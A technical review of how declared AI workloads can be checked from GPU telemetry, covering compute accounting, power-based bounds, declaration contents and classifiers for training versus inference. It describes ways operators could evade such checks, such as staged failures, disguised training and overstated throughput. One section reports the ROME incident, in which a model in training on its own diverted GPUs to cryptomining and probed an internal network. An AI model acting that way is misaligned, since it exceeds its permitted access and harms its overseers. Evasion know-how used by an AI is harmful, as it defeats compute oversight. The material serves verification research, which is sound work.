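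A hidden job that runs only in spare capacity may still show up in electrical readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran training as a second process beside declared inference on one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current in the GPU's supply cable. In three runs, the training was meant to take 25, 50 and 75% of the GPU's time. A detector trained only on declared work flagged every five-second window in all three, without using any data on whether the inference job had slowed down. The result comes from a single run at each share and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

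### Accounting for the operations

Besides checking whether the declared job has slowed down, a checker can test whether the declared jobs explain all the work the chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The operator tries to show that the unexplained operations, or hours of chip time, are too few for a violation. Baker and colleagues propose a version that uses sensors outside the chips to estimate the total work.

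Let W be the number of operations the chips perform per second. If declared job i processes rᵢ tokens per second and needs cᵢ operations per token, the unexplained work is

U = W − (c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …)

For a model with N parameters, c is about 2N for inference and 6N for training.

For example, an operator might declare that a server with eight GPUs only runs a 70-billion-parameter model, serving 10,000 tokens per second. Each GPU has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The checker finds that the GPUs are running at 40% of their peak.

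| Quantity | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the server | 8 × 989 trillion | 7.9 quadrillion |
| Work done | 40% of the peak | 3.2 quadrillion |
| Work the declaration explains | 10,000 × 2 × 70 billion | 1.4 quadrillion |
| Unexplained work | 3.2 − 1.4 quadrillion | 1.8 quadrillion |

Training the same model takes 420 billion operations per token, so the unexplained work would be enough to train it on about 4,200 tokens per second.

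That comes to some 360 million tokens a day, which is more than enough to adapt an existing model to a new purpose. It is far too few to train a new model from scratch, since 15 trillion tokens would take more than a century. But a data centre with the same gap on a thousand such servers could process the 15 trillion tokens in about six weeks, if the servers worked together as efficiently. A percentage gap that a checker could ignore on one server may therefore be serious across a data centre.

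The operation count sets only an upper limit on the hidden job, which also has to fit in memory. Conventional full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, so training a second 70-billion-parameter model would take 1,120 GB. The server's eight 80 GB GPUs have only 640 GB in total, and the model being served uses 140 GB of that, so the second model would not fit. A 7-billion-parameter model would fit, and the unexplained operations could train it on about 42,000 tokens per second.

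### Errors in the total

The calculation needs W, but NVML does not count operations. The nearest available estimate, used by Pedersen and colleagues, combines tensor-core activity with clock speed. It gives a percentage of peak, and the peak depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the published peaks for NVIDIA's A100 as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones. The H100's peak also doubles with 8-bit numbers. If the server in the example used 8-bit numbers, 40% of peak would mean 6.3 quadrillion operations per second, and the unexplained part would grow from 1.8 to 4.9 quadrillion. The declaration therefore has to include the number format, and the checker has to confirm it.

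GPU utilisation would be a much worse substitute for an operation count. Memory speed usually limits text generation. An H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second from its memory, so eight of them can read the model's 140 GB of weights about 190 times per second. Each read produces one token for every user in the batch. With 52 users, the server would reach its declared 10,000 tokens per second at full memory speed, but its arithmetic units would run at only 18% of their peak. Utilisation could still be 100%. A checker who took this to mean 100% of peak arithmetic would find 6.5 quadrillion unexplained operations per second on an honest server.

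Power draw is a more physical measure, but the energy per operation varies a great deal. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for the same kind of 16-bit multiplication, mostly depending on the numbers being multiplied. The same energy can therefore pay for twice as much work. They turn this uncertainty into a limit on hidden work. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and γ the peak speed of the hidden job's number format divided by that of the declared format. As a fraction of capacity, hidden work can be at most

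β = min[ E(h), (1 − h)γ ]

where E(h) is the amount of hidden work that the uncertainty about energy could conceal. The second term is the amount that fits into the time the declared work leaves free. In the example, h is 0.18, so with equal formats the second term is 0.82.

In the worst case, a checker who knows only the power draw and the declared format cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the A100's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden job may use the faster 8-bit format. Real schedules may never reach this theoretical limit, but in an experiment Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity by running the declared job on numbers that take less energy to multiply. If the checker reruns the declared work and measures its energy use, the limit falls to 0.34. The checker must also know the clock speed at which the operator ran the job, and no method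 of determining that speed without trusting the operator is ready for use.

### Errors in the explained part

The other half of the calculation can also be wrong, and the most likely mistake in the example is an innocent one. Operators often report throughput in generated tokens, but the GPU also has to process users' prompts, at about the same 2N operations per token. If the server read 12,600 prompt tokens per second as well as generating 10,000, the prompts would account for all the unexplained computation. They would need to be only about a quarter longer than the answers, and for a chatbot that summarises documents they can be many times longer. A useful declaration would have to count prompt tokens and generated tokens separately.

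The 2N estimate is too low for long texts because it leaves out most of the arithmetic of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), this makes almost no difference for short texts. But once the text's length in tokens reaches about three times the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token), attention needs as much arithmetic as the feed-forward layers, which normally hold most of the model's parameters. For a width of 8,192, typical of a 70-billion-parameter model, this happens at roughly 25,000 tokens.

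Declared training has a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart note that training jobs often save memory by repeating some calculations instead of storing the results. A job that repeats the whole forward pass performs about 8N operations per token instead of 6N, so the 6N formula accounts for only three quarters of its work. If a checker allows for the repeated work without confirming that it happens, the operator could skip it and use the remaining quarter for a hidden job.

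A larger difficulty is that the party under inspection declares the throughput. The operator of a traffic camera has an incentive to measure the frame rate honestly, because a miner harms the operator. An operator hiding a training job would benefit from overstating throughput. In the example, declaring 22,600 tokens per second instead of 10,000 would make the gap disappear. The bounds that Kimpson and colleagues calculate do not solve this, because they assume that the declared work took place.

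A checker can avoid relying on the declared throughput by supplying a job and measuring how much it slows down. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send the GPU small puzzles and time the answers. Some are hash puzzles like those in mining, and others use matrix multiplication to occupy the tensor cores. On an NVIDIA T4, hash puzzles took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and a model with 7 billion parameters caused a longer delay than one with 1.1 billion. Matrix puzzles on an H100 showed the same pattern.

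The declared job slows the puzzles too, so the checker needs to know how much delay that job would cause by itself. Running puzzles continuously also uses power and noticeably reduces the number of tokens the declared job can serve. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure false alarms and missed jobs, so it is not yet clear how small a hidden job their method could find.

Future hardware could count the operations directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an extra processor beside each accelerator that would record how much computation went into each intermediate result and attach the count as a receipt others can verify. Adding up the receipts would give the total for a finished model. This total would replace the operator's estimate of the declared work, but existing GPU readings don't include such receipts.

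### The ROME incident

In one known case, the unwanted job on an AI training system came from the model being trained. A team linked to Alibaba trained this language model, ROME, to do programming tasks. It has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at any time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good results. ROME had to be able to run code to attempt its tasks.

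*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report by ROME's developers, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptomining. The team first suspected a configuration error or a break-in. When the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, they compared the times with their system telemetry and the records of the training episodes. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that ROME had started these actions itself, although none of its tasks called for mining.

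Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) refers to attempted mining, but the developers write that they observed GPU capacity being diverted from training to mining, which raised their costs. They do not say how many GPUs were involved, for how long, or how many hashes the miner computed, so nobody can calculate how much training throughput was lost.

GPU readings played no part in the first alert, and the developers mention none in their account of the investigation, though their "system telemetry" may have included some. They say the first sign did not come from their training curves. These curves usually show the model's reward or error at each step, so a miner that only slowed the steps would not change them. Step time might have revealed the miner, but it varies a lot in this kind of training anyway, because some tasks take many more actions than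 others and the model often waits for its tools.

The firewall could catch the mining because a miner normally has to keep communicating with computers outside the network. A hidden training job whose data is already on the servers doesn't, so it could run for weeks without causing traffic that a firewall would flag.

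## How checking a declaration differs from looking for mining

A mining detector has to recognise one kind of program, while a declaration checker has to determine whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips did, which also means ruling out programs nobody has described in advance.

### One unwanted program or every alternative

Let x be a chip's readings over some period, and let R(w) be the range of readings that a workload w could plausibly produce. If M stands for mining, a detector tests whether

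x ∈ R(M)

which means that the readings lie within the range for mining. M may cover dozens of algorithms, but a developer can list them, run each one and record the results.

For a declaration check, let D be the declared work and V the set of all workloads that would break the declaration. The checker wants to establish that

x ∈ R(D), and x ∉ R(v) for every v in V

The readings must fit the declared work and nothing in V. V includes every training run an operator might want to hide, with any model, data and software, at any speed, alone or mixed with other work. Nobody can record examples of all these runs, and an operator can design a new one after learning how the check works.

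A good fit with the declaration proves little by itself. Suppose an H100 draws about 600 watts for an hour, and that this reading (x) occurs in 30% of hours under the declared job (D) and in 30% of hours under some hidden job (v). The reading doesn't change the odds between the two jobs, because evidence multiplies those odds by p(x | D) / p(x | v), which is 1 here. A bad fit is more informative. If the declared job would almost never produce the readings, something is wrong with the declaration or the machine, though the cause may be an honest mistake or a broken fan.

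An ordinary classifier is not enough to check a declaration, because it can only choose among the labels it was trained on. A classifier trained on mining, AI training and inference will give one of these labels even to a weather simulation. A probability of 0.99 for inference means only that the readings resemble its inference examples far more than its other examples. A hidden job unlike any of the examples could still have produced those readings.

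### What a declaration could contain

A check can exclude very little unless the declaration is precise, because a vague one such as "This server runs AI jobs" would fit almost any readings. A useful declaration would give the job type, model size, chips, start and end times, and throughput, along with the number format and separate token counts that compute accounting requires.

The following table builds up a declaration for a hypothetical training run on H100s. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory and can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

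| Added to the declaration | What the checker can then expect |
|---|---|
| Training spread over many GPUs | Busy GPUs that repeatedly exchange data |
| 70 billion parameters, all of them trained | At least 1,120 GB of memory in use, so at least 14 GPUs |
| 1,024 GPUs and 900,000 tokens per second | About 37% of peak arithmetic |
| 4 million tokens per step | A pattern that repeats every 4.4 seconds |
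| A saved copy of the model every 500 steps | A brief interruption every 37 minutes |
| 15 trillion tokens in total | An end after about 193 days |

The 37% is 900,000 tokens per second times 420 billion operations per token, divided by the peak of all 1,024 GPUs. Each row rules out some alternatives. A 30-billion-parameter model trained at the same token rate would run at only 16% of peak, and there is no reason to expect a chatbot's workload to repeat every 4.4 seconds. Readings taken once per second can reveal a cycle of that length, but not one shorter than two seconds.

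Baker and colleagues would require much more in a declaration, including the model weights, the training and usage data, the training code, and anything else the verification method needs, such as intermediate results or hardware utilisation. Because this material is a company's most valuable property, they propose that the checker never see it directly. A protected system would run agreed tests on it and release only a small amount of information, such as whether the operator passed. Operators would also declare which large clusters they own, which they consider less sensitive because a rival cannot copy a model from a list of data centres.

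More detail also gives an honest operator more ways to be wrong. If engineers double the batch size halfway through the run, each step takes about twice as long and the declared 4.4 seconds is no longer correct. The declaration therefore needs tolerances and a procedure for amendments, and every tolerance leaves some room for hidden work. The checker should receive the declaration, at least in sealed form, before the job starts, because an operator who can write it after seeing the readings can describe whatever job fits them.

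### Correct declarations and complete ones

An operator who declares a workload claims both that the declared jobs ran as stated and that the chips did nothing else. If the operator serves the declared model but also trains another one during idle periods, the declaration is correct but incomplete. An operator who reports a busy day when the server sat idle has made an incorrect declaration, but there is no hidden work.

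Baker and colleagues build their framework around this division and split each side in two. For declared work, they ask whether the declaration is accurate and, separately, whether the work it describes is allowed. For example, an operator might openly declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope nobody notices. For undeclared work, they distinguish hidden jobs on declared chips from chips the operator never declared.

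No on-device check can find undeclared chips. Even perfect readings from 10,000 monitored GPUs would not reveal another 10,000 in a warehouse or behind a locked door in the same building. The same limit applies to the device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which would record a data centre's network traffic. The paper covers the accuracy of declarations and hidden work on declared clusters, and leaves undeclared chips out of scope. Finding those chips is a task for inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

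This limits what better telemetry can achieve. An operator who wants to break the rules will choose the least risky way, so Baker and colleagues rate a verification system by its weakest part. If the checker would catch a false declaration or a hidden job on declared chips 95% of the time, but would find a secret data centre only 20% of the time, the system's detection rate is about 20%. If each part of the system allows hidden work just below a limit L, an operator could do nearly L on declared chips and nearly L on secret ones, for a total of nearly 2L, so they suggest setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit.

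### Training under a false description

Telemetry is most useful for catching an operator who declares training as inference. Full training needs several times as much memory as inference with the same model, and its steps repeat at the same pace even overnight, when a chatbot has few users. An operator can weaken these signs, for example by training only a small set of added weights, which takes much less memory. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier was 98.2% accurate over all the workloads they recorded, but only 43 to 87% accurate on unfamiliar disguises designed with knowledge of how it works.

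Replacing one training run with another of the same size leaves almost nothing to detect. If both runs use the same model design, batch size and number format, the GPUs perform the same sequence of multiplications whether the text is poetry or virology. Companies accept GPU readings because they reveal little about the training data, but for the same reason the checker can't tell the two runs apart. The values being multiplied affect power draw, but two large collections of ordinary text would probably give nearly the same average power draw.

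The swap does not matter under a cap on the total computation used for training. But Baker and colleagues also consider rules that restrict models specialised for military purposes or halt work on a model judged too dangerous. An operator could break either rule by swapping one run for another, and telemetry would not show the swap.

Extra training steps are easier to find, provided the declaration gives times and step counts, because the checker can count the repetitions. In the invented run, 10% more steps would take another 19 days at the declared speed. To fit them into the declared 193 days, the operator would have to cut each step from 4.4 to 4.0 seconds, which would raise the arithmetic rate from 37% to 41% of peak. Step time is better evidence than the arithmetic rate because engineers' own throughput figures can be wrong by far more than four percentage points.

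GPU failures complicate the count of training steps. When a GPU breaks down, engineers restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since then. If they save a copy every 500 steps, they repeat 250 steps per failure on average. One failure a day would mean repeating about 48,000 steps out of 3.75 million, or 1.3%. An operator could stage failures and use the "repeated" steps to train on other data, and the readings would look like those of a real restart.

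A job can also be significant even when it is small compared with the declared one beside it. Two percent of the operations in the invented run would be enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, and no estimate of total work based on GPU readings is accurate to 2%. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing partly for this reason, and warn that small deployments could go undetected within the error margins of external sensors.

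Where the small job runs affects how visible it is. If it has 20 of the 1,024 GPUs to itself, those 20 will not follow the 4.4-second cycle of the others. If it shares GPUs with the declared job, the checker has to separate their combined readings. *eACGM* (2025) tested a related task by assigning several processes to the same GPUs and looking for abnormal readings without labelled examples. Its accuracy was 65%, the best of the seven methods it compared, while a random forest reached 64%.

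### When one job generates and learns

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and training, so neither label alone describes it. The model first generates many attempts at a set of tasks, which takes only forward passes, and a program or another model grades them. The GPUs then run forward and backward passes on the graded attempts and update the weights. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

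If the system trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations, because training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it. Generation can still take most of the time, because memory speed limits it. If generation ran at 10% of peak throughput and training at 40%, generation would take 57% of the time, or 84% if the system trained on only one attempt in four. A classifier that labels each half-minute separately could therefore label most of the job as inference, even though the job's purpose is to change the weights.

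Operators can also put generation and learning on separate GPUs. The generating GPUs do the same work as a chatbot server, except that they occasionally receive new weights. GPU telemetry doesn't show whether the text they produce goes to a customer or into a training run in another building.

Rahman and Tajdari's list of ordinary training runs includes supervised training, training spread over several GPUs and fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning. The closest match to reinforcement learning is among their disguised workloads, some of which hide training by mixing in two to twenty times as much inference. That mixture is normal in reinforcement learning, so a checker who treated it as a sign of evasion would accuse honest operators.

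A better declaration would describe the phases instead of choosing one label. It would state which GPUs generate, how many tokens they produce, how many of those tokens the system learns from and how often the weights are transferred. A verifier could then use telemetry to check the length of the phases and look for the transfers, each of which would be 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. The rule would have to specify whether generation counts towards a limit on training. In the example where the system learns from one attempt in four, excluding generation would omit more than half of the operations.

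### Mining with matrix multiplication

Some cryptocurrency mining now uses the same arithmetic as AI. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes a proof of work based on multiplying matrices. The scheme is meant to let AI companies earn cryptocurrency from multiplications they would have done anyway.

The miner chooses two matrices, A and B, and adds unpredictable noise matrices, E and F, which a hash function generates from A, B and a random seed. It then computes

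(A + E)(B + F) = AB + AF + E(B + F)

block by block and hashes the intermediate results. A hash below the target wins, as in ordinary mining. Finally, the miner subtracts the last two terms to recover AB, the product it wanted.

The noise prevents miners from saving work by choosing easy matrices, such as ones full of zeros. Each noise matrix is the product of two thin matrices of width r, so removing the noise takes little computation. For matrices of size n × n, the main multiplication takes about n³ steps and each of the seven extra ones about n²r. With n = 40,000, a size the paper gives for large language models, and r = 128, the extra multiplications add about 2% to the work, not counting the hashing. If the miner hashed only the final product, setting A and B to zero would reduce the work to computing EF, which is quick because E and F are products of thin matrices. Hashing the intermediate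 results is meant to remove this shortcut. The scheme's security still depends on a conjecture in the 2026 conference version by Komargodski and Weinstein.

The cryptocurrency Pearl put the scheme into practice in spring 2026, and Philpot (2026) describes a rush to mine it on GPUs in late May. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, found that the network verifies the multiplication but not where the matrices came from. Miners earn as much from random matrices as from real AI work, and those who also run inference lose an estimated 10 to 30% of their mining speed. Basu found no sign of AI software in the most widely used mining program and estimates that the network, equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090 cards, does no useful AI computation.

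The table compares the readings Basu took while mining Pearl with those Basu would expect from inference with similarly large matrices.

| Reading | Pearl mining, measured | Inference, expected |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | 95 to 100% | Regular phases of low activity |
| Share of memory bandwidth in use | Below 30% | 60 to 80% |
| Memory used | 2.7 to 3.7 GB | 16 to 40 GB |

Memory use is the clearest difference, but here low use suggests mining, whereas Tanana's threshold for ordinary miners was at least 96% of the card's memory. A Pearl miner would use at most about 15% of the memory on a 24 GB RTX 3090, so Tanana's detector would classify it as harmless. A miner could also raise its memory use by reserving 30 GB and leaving it empty. Basu did not record any inference jobs for comparison, so the two columns may overlap more than the table suggests.

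Pearl mining looks even more like training, at least in simple tests. The "training" job that Benda and colleagues recorded on the L40S was one matrix multiplication repeated without pause, which is close to what a Pearl miner does. A classifier that learned from this recording would probably label Pearl mining as training. In the same study, a program limited by memory speed drew 237 watts at 100% utilisation, while the matrix multiplication drew 349 watts. Power draw could therefore help to separate Pearl mining from mining limited by memory speed, but not from AI work that consists of the same multiplications.

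Language-model training can combine constant high utilisation with little data going in or out, the same signs that Basu suggests rental platforms could use to recognise miners. At four bytes per token, the invented run reads only about 3.5 kilobytes of text per GPU per second. Traffic between GPUs is a better sign, because GPUs can mine independently but have to exchange data in a large training run. If the operator declares a training run on 1,024 GPUs and the links between them carry almost no traffic, the declaration is false.

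Mining Pearl on stolen accelerators would be profitable. By Basu's figures, an H100 earned about $1.63 an hour at Pearl's June 2026 price. Somebody renting the GPU for $1.50 an hour would barely make a profit, but an intruder who paid nothing would keep about $39 per GPU per day.

A real AI job that mines as it works, as Komargodski and colleagues intended, would be much harder to notice. It would use the expected memory and exchange data at the expected times, and might run only a few percent slower. If an employee secretly kept the coins, the employer would call it cryptojacking, but a checker concerned with undeclared AI models could ignore the mining because the job produces no undeclared model. *SEDULity* (2025) proposes a blockchain in which machine-learning training is itself the mining work. A detector could not classify a job on such a network as either "mining" or "training", because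 the job would be both.

### Irregular jobs and alarms without labels

Unlike a hash loop, an AI job pauses for many reasons. A training run stops to save its weights, waits for data or for its slowest GPU, and restarts after failures. Engineers also interrupt it to evaluate the model, which takes only forward passes, so a correctly declared training run can look like inference for several minutes. Inference load rises and falls with the number of users. All these changes are compatible with a correct declaration, but any of them could also conceal an undeclared job.

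Labelled examples of every such change would be hard to collect and soon out of date. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) makes this point about computing clusters in general, where new hardware and workloads keep producing new patterns. Anomaly detection avoids the need for labels by learning what is usual and flagging departures from it.

In *Seeing is believing*, Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, Unveil, which they built for cloud providers who cannot see inside their customers' virtual machines. It looks for faults that slow a job down without crashing it. Ten times per second, it records about 400 readings from the GPUs, processors, memory, storage and network. Every second, it summarises the last three seconds and uses three statistical methods to compare them with everything earlier in the same run. If at least two methods classify those three seconds as unusual, Unveil flags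 them. The monitoring slows the job by less than 2%.

In one test, Unveil took less than 34 seconds to detect a power limit that cut the throughput of GPUs serving a language model by 7%. It also handled normal changes in a fine-tuning job well, with only 1% of the flagged windows coinciding with a change of phase. Prodigy, an older system, did much worse in a separate comparison. After it was trained on one healthy run, more than half of the values from other healthy runs had error scores above its alarm threshold.

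Unveil's low rate of false alarms does not mean it would raise few in a declaration check. After flagging a window, Unveil compares it with a list of known faults and acts only if it finds a match. Chen and colleagues report that none of the flagged windows in healthy runs matched a known fault, but this does not count the unmatched windows, which go into a log for engineers. A hidden training job would not be on the list of faults, so the checker would have to investigate the unmatched windows. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of early warnings of GPU failure, notes that without a record of actual failures, it is hard to tell whether an anomaly matters or only reflects a change in the workload.

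Like other baselines, Unveil may also miss a problem that is present from the start and stays stable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of Unveil. A hidden job running at a constant rate could be such a problem. Unveil is better suited to catching an intruder who arrives in the middle of a run.

A checker could instead compare the readings with what the declaration predicts, such as the 37% of peak and the 4.4-second steps in the invented run. If the predictions were accurate enough, this comparison could reveal a job that didn't match its declaration from the start. Kimpson's detector for GPU supply current needs no such predictions because it learns from recordings of the declared work, but the checker must be certain that those recordings contain nothing else.

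## How training is told apart from inference and other work

Comparing readings with a full declaration requires precise predictions or clean recordings of the declared work. A checker could start by testing only whether a GPU is training a model. A classifier can learn to detect training from labelled examples, much as a mining detector learns to detect mining.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 jobs on V100 GPUs and invited others to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was running. This early public test of labelling AI jobs from GPU readings was meant to help computing centres match jobs to machines. Each example covers one minute of seven GPU readings, taken about nine times per second. Their best random forest used only 28 numbers per example, which describe how much each reading varied and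 how each pair of readings varied together. It was right 93% of the time on minutes from the middle of a job but 82% of the time on the first minute, probably because most jobs look alike while they load their data.

All these jobs were training jobs, so the challenge did not test whether readings can separate training from inference, or AI from other work. Later papers nonetheless cite it on that point. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes the underlying collection as one of the most detailed open datasets of its kind.

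### The recordings

Rahman and Tajdari built the closest counterpart to a mining detector. They took the nine basic NVML readings once per second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card with 6 GB of memory to the B200 with 192 GB.

| Kind of run | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion parameters |
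| Disguised training | 421 | Training at reduced speed or mixed with inference |
| Inference | 352 | Chat models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other work | 185 | 65 scientific, 36 mining, 36 rendering or video, 34 idle, 14 miscellaneous |

The 36 mining runs make up less than 3% of the total. The classifier has no label for mining and treats these runs as "other" work, like a 3D render or an idle GPU. Rahman and Tajdari do not report how many of the mining runs it classified correctly.

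The runs total about 117 GPU-hours, or five minutes of GPU time each on average. A frontier training run lasts weeks and includes hardware failures, restarts and long evaluations, few of which would show up in five minutes. The paper's counts of distinct workloads range from 149 to 162, so each workload has about nine runs on average, often on different GPUs.

### What the 166 features measure

The classifier works on short windows of readings. In the main test, each window lasts 30 seconds and a new one starts every 15 seconds. For each window, the software calculates 166 numbers, called features.

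| Family | Number of features | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic statistics | 9 readings × 13 = 117 | Level, spread and shape of each reading |
| Autocorrelation | 3 readings × 5 = 15 | Whether a reading resembles its own earlier values |
| Other features | 34 | Links between readings, slow cycles, memory growth, idle time |

The basic statistics include the mean, the standard deviation, several percentiles and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Autocorrelation measures repetition. For n readings x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄, the autocorrelation at a lag of k seconds is

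r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

If power dips every five seconds, r(5) and r(10) are high because each dip lines up with another, while r(2) is low. The classifier uses lags of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds for utilisation, power and memory.

Rahman and Tajdari name about a dozen of the remaining 34 features. One divides power by utilisation, which helps distinguish a kernel that is calculating from one waiting for memory. Another uses a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular cycles, to look for repetition in the power draw. Others measure how often the GPU switches between busy and idle, a common pattern in inference. Several describe how memory use grows during the first 30 seconds of a job and when it levels off, so a checker who starts recording partway through the job cannot calculate them.

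### Two decisions in sequence

One random forest classifies the work as machine learning or not. If it is machine learning, a second forest, trained only on machine-learning runs, classifies it as training or inference.

Deciding first whether a window is machine learning, and then whether it is training or inference, can change the result. Suppose a single classifier gives a window a 35% chance of being training, 25% of being inference and 40% of being something else. It would label the window "something else", even though the combined chance of machine learning is 60%. With two stages, the window would pass the first as machine learning, and the second would label it training because 35% is higher than 25%.

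The first stage uses all 166 features because absolute levels, such as peak memory and power, are good indicators of whether a job is machine learning. Rahman and Tajdari list tensor-core use among these levels, but none of their nine readings measures it.

The second stage drops the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed because thresholds learned from them on one chip may not fit another, as with NVIDIA's V100 mining classifier. Suppose power alternates between 240 and 300 watts on a small card and between 560 and 700 watts on an H100. The means are 270 and 630 watts, but the coefficient of variation is 0.11 in both cases. A classifier that uses only relative measures like this can apply what it learned on one chip to the other. Dropping the levels also makes it harder for an operator to pass off training as inference by adjusting the average load.

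### Pooled accuracy and held-out GPUs

Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, keeping all windows from each run together. They tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. Over the whole collection, accuracy was 98.2%. The classifier caught 98.9% of windows from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes.

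In a second test, the classifier was trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, with each model left out in turn. It scored 100% on eight of the nine models and 99.8% on the B200 (the paper's text gives 99.4%). These scores are higher than the earlier 98.2%, even though an unfamiliar chip should make the task harder, mainly because the second test left out disguised training, which makes up 30% of all runs and counts towards the 98.2%.

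When one GPU model is held out for testing, the training data still includes most of the same jobs, run on other chips. On the laptop card, a classifier trained on other runs from the same laptop was 95.1% accurate, while one trained on the eight other GPU models scored 100%. A larger and more varied set of examples evidently helped more than training on the same chip. Variety of hardware also matters, since classifiers trained on a single consumer card were often right less than half the time on data-centre GPUs.

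A third test by Rahman and Tajdari is more relevant to new kinds of jobs. They held out one undisguised workload at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6%.

Only training runs were disguised, so every false positive is an honest job. A classifier that makes no mistakes on honest jobs cannot also flag 3% of their windows, so the near-perfect scores and the 3.06% false-positive rate must come from different training data or different ways of scoring. Most likely, learning to recognise training disguised as inference made the classifier mislabel real inference as training more often.

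Something similar happened with the two-stage forest classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, which uses the current in a GPU's supply cable. Kimpson tried two versions of it on new recordings of a permitted job that only processed prompts. The version trained without disguised runs wrongly labelled 2.4% of the windows as training, and the version trained with them wrongly labelled 100%. Kimpson's equipment and model differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's, so the disguised runs may not be the only cause, but a checker who adopts a classifier trained with disguised runs should expect its false-positive rate to change.

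### Energy per token and power at one moment

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training must use three times as much energy per token as inference. This assumes that an operation uses about the same energy in both. But generating text also requires reading the model's weights from memory, which uses a lot of energy that is spread across all the users in a batch.

The table gives the estimated energy per token for a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s, based on the peak speeds from the earlier examples and assumed power values.

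| Job | Tokens per GPU per second | Assumed power | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at 40% of peak | 940 | 700 W | 0.74 J |
| Generating text for 52 users at once | 1,250 | 500 W | 0.40 J |
| Generating text for 10 users at once | 240 | 500 W | 2.1 J |

Training uses about twice as much energy per token as generation for 52 users, but about a third as much as generation for 10 users. The comparison also depends on the mix of prompts and answers. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that generation, rather than prompt processing, accounts for nearly all of the energy used in inference. The three-to-one ratio in operations is therefore not a reliable guide to the ratio in energy.

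A checker who measures power at only one moment learns even less. Inference begins with prefill, in which the GPU processes the whole prompt, and continues with decode, in which it generates the output token by token. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that prefill draws high power briefly, while decode draws lower power for much longer. In a test on an NVIDIA A800, *AIMeter* (2025) measured peak power almost 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode. One inference job can therefore move between two power levels without any training.

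Some inference jobs probably draw about as much power as training. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, expect a fixed batch of requests, processed as fast as possible, to run close to the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for an H100. They expect the power draw to be lower on average and more variable when a service answers users as requests arrive. Summarising a million documents overnight could therefore draw about as much power on average as training a model.

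Training and inference are easier to tell apart by the power use of a whole cluster. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study by Patel and colleagues in which training came within about 3% of the available power, while inference left about 21% unused. Individual inference servers also had high peaks, but at different times, whereas GPUs in a training run work in step and peak together. The gap comes largely from this synchronisation, so readings from one GPU would not show it.

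Power draw does not determine the number of operations either. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation on an A100 can vary by a factor of about two, so 200 watts used for arithmetic could support anywhere from 91 to 182 trillion operations per second.

Rahman and Tajdari's own design also makes little direct use of the energy argument. Its second stage drops average power along with other levels, so that stage cannot learn that training draws more power than inference. They added features for cumulative energy when they hardened the classifier, but over a fixed-length window, energy is average power multiplied by a constant. Such a feature therefore adds new information only if it counts from the start of the job, and then it partly measures how long the job has been running.

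### Inference in training's range

Another possible shortcut is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a job performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. At an H100's peak arithmetic and memory speeds, a job must perform about 295 16-bit operations per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. Below that, memory bandwidth limits the job's speed.

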